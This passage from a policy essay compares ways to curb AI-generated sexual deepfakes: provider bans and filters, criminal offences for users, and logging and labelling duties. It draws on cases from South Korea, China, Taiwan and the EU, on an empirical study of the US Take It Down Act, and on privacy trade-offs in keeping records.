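Because the ban is so precise, it leaves out pictures of women in underwear or swimwear, which were part of the Grok scandal. South Korea's broader standard would cover more of them. A judge can apply that standard to one picture, knowing who made it and why, but a company applying it to millions of requests would have to guess, and would probably refuse ordinary beach photographs. Fontana and colleagues found that the harm often lay in combining a photograph with an edit that looked harmless by itself, so a filter that checks only for nudity or explicit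 words will also miss many harmful requests. A narrow rule for providers and a broader offence for users would suit what companies and courts are each able to judge.

Filters also don't reach private copies of models. A criminal offence for users applies whatever tool they choose, so it is the only one of the five levers that covers all three sources, at least in theory. Taiwan's offence has a gap for private use, though, and the European ban may have the same one. Alexandersson writes that the ban applies to private individuals, but the AI Act's definition of "deployer" excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who makes sexual deepfakes for personal use may therefore be liable only under national criminal law.

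It is uncertain whether such offences deter people. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied the effects of the Take It Down Act, an American law that makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without consent and requires platforms to remove them. The House of Representatives passed it on 28 April 2025. A week later, one of the largest deepfake sites closed after a service provider cut it off. The researchers compared the number of deepfake posts on three other forums with the number they would have expected from trends in other kinds of pornography there.

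Activity did not fall significantly anywhere. One forum had about 740 more deepfake posts a week than expected, and a request board on another had about 3,300 more. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86% asked for a sexual deepfake, mostly of private individuals whom users described as girlfriends, colleagues or classmates.

The study can't separate the effect of the law from that of the closure, and on one forum the rise began in March, before either. AI tools were also improving quickly, which could have increased deepfake posts relative to other pornography without any change in the law. Users did know about the rules, and *It Takes a Forum* quotes a post from August 2025 assuring British members that their law did not yet cover AI pornography of celebrities. But the researchers saw no sign that the forums were removing posts, so the figures mostly show what happened while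 enforcement was only a threat. In South Korea, recorded offences fell in a year when police more than tripled their undercover investigations. Together, the two cases are weak evidence that an offence has little effect without active policing, which is expensive.

### Logs, labels and privacy

Duties on AI providers and prosecutions of users can support each other. In China, for example, hidden marks, logs and verified accounts can help police trace an image to its maker. Jarovsky notes that the European Union now requires the marks too, even from generative AI systems that were on the market before August 2026.

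A supplier's records can also lead police to many users at once, as they did with the South Korean seller and his 112 customers, but only where buying or keeping a deepfake is a crime. It is a crime in South Korea, but the country's AI law does not require image services to verify their customers. China has verified accounts, but buying or keeping a deepfake is not an offence there.

Keeping complete logs would reduce the privacy of everyone who uses the service. The logs would show what people asked for in private, including lawful sexual material, and a provider that also stored the pictures would hold the victims' photographs alongside the fakes. Google mishandled similarly sensitive information when it disclosed victims' removal requests. Consent checks also create sensitive records. The European regulation expects services that offer intimate images to collect proof that the person depicted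 agreed, which links a name to a nude picture. If those records leaked, they would harm people who had done nothing wrong.

Providers can limit this risk by storing less data. Instead of keeping each image, a service could keep an account number and a digital fingerprint of the image for a few months. That is enough to confirm a match when police bring a reported picture. The regulation lets providers track and report misuse only in full compliance with privacy law, though its recitals leave the details open.

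Some useful measures don't require police access. In the Grok sample, 170 repeat users accounted for 56% of the confirmed cases, and nine people accounted for a fifth. X could suspend these users' accounts using information it already has. The nine might switch to another service or run a model on their own computers, where there are no logs, and police would again depend on a complaint or a seized device.
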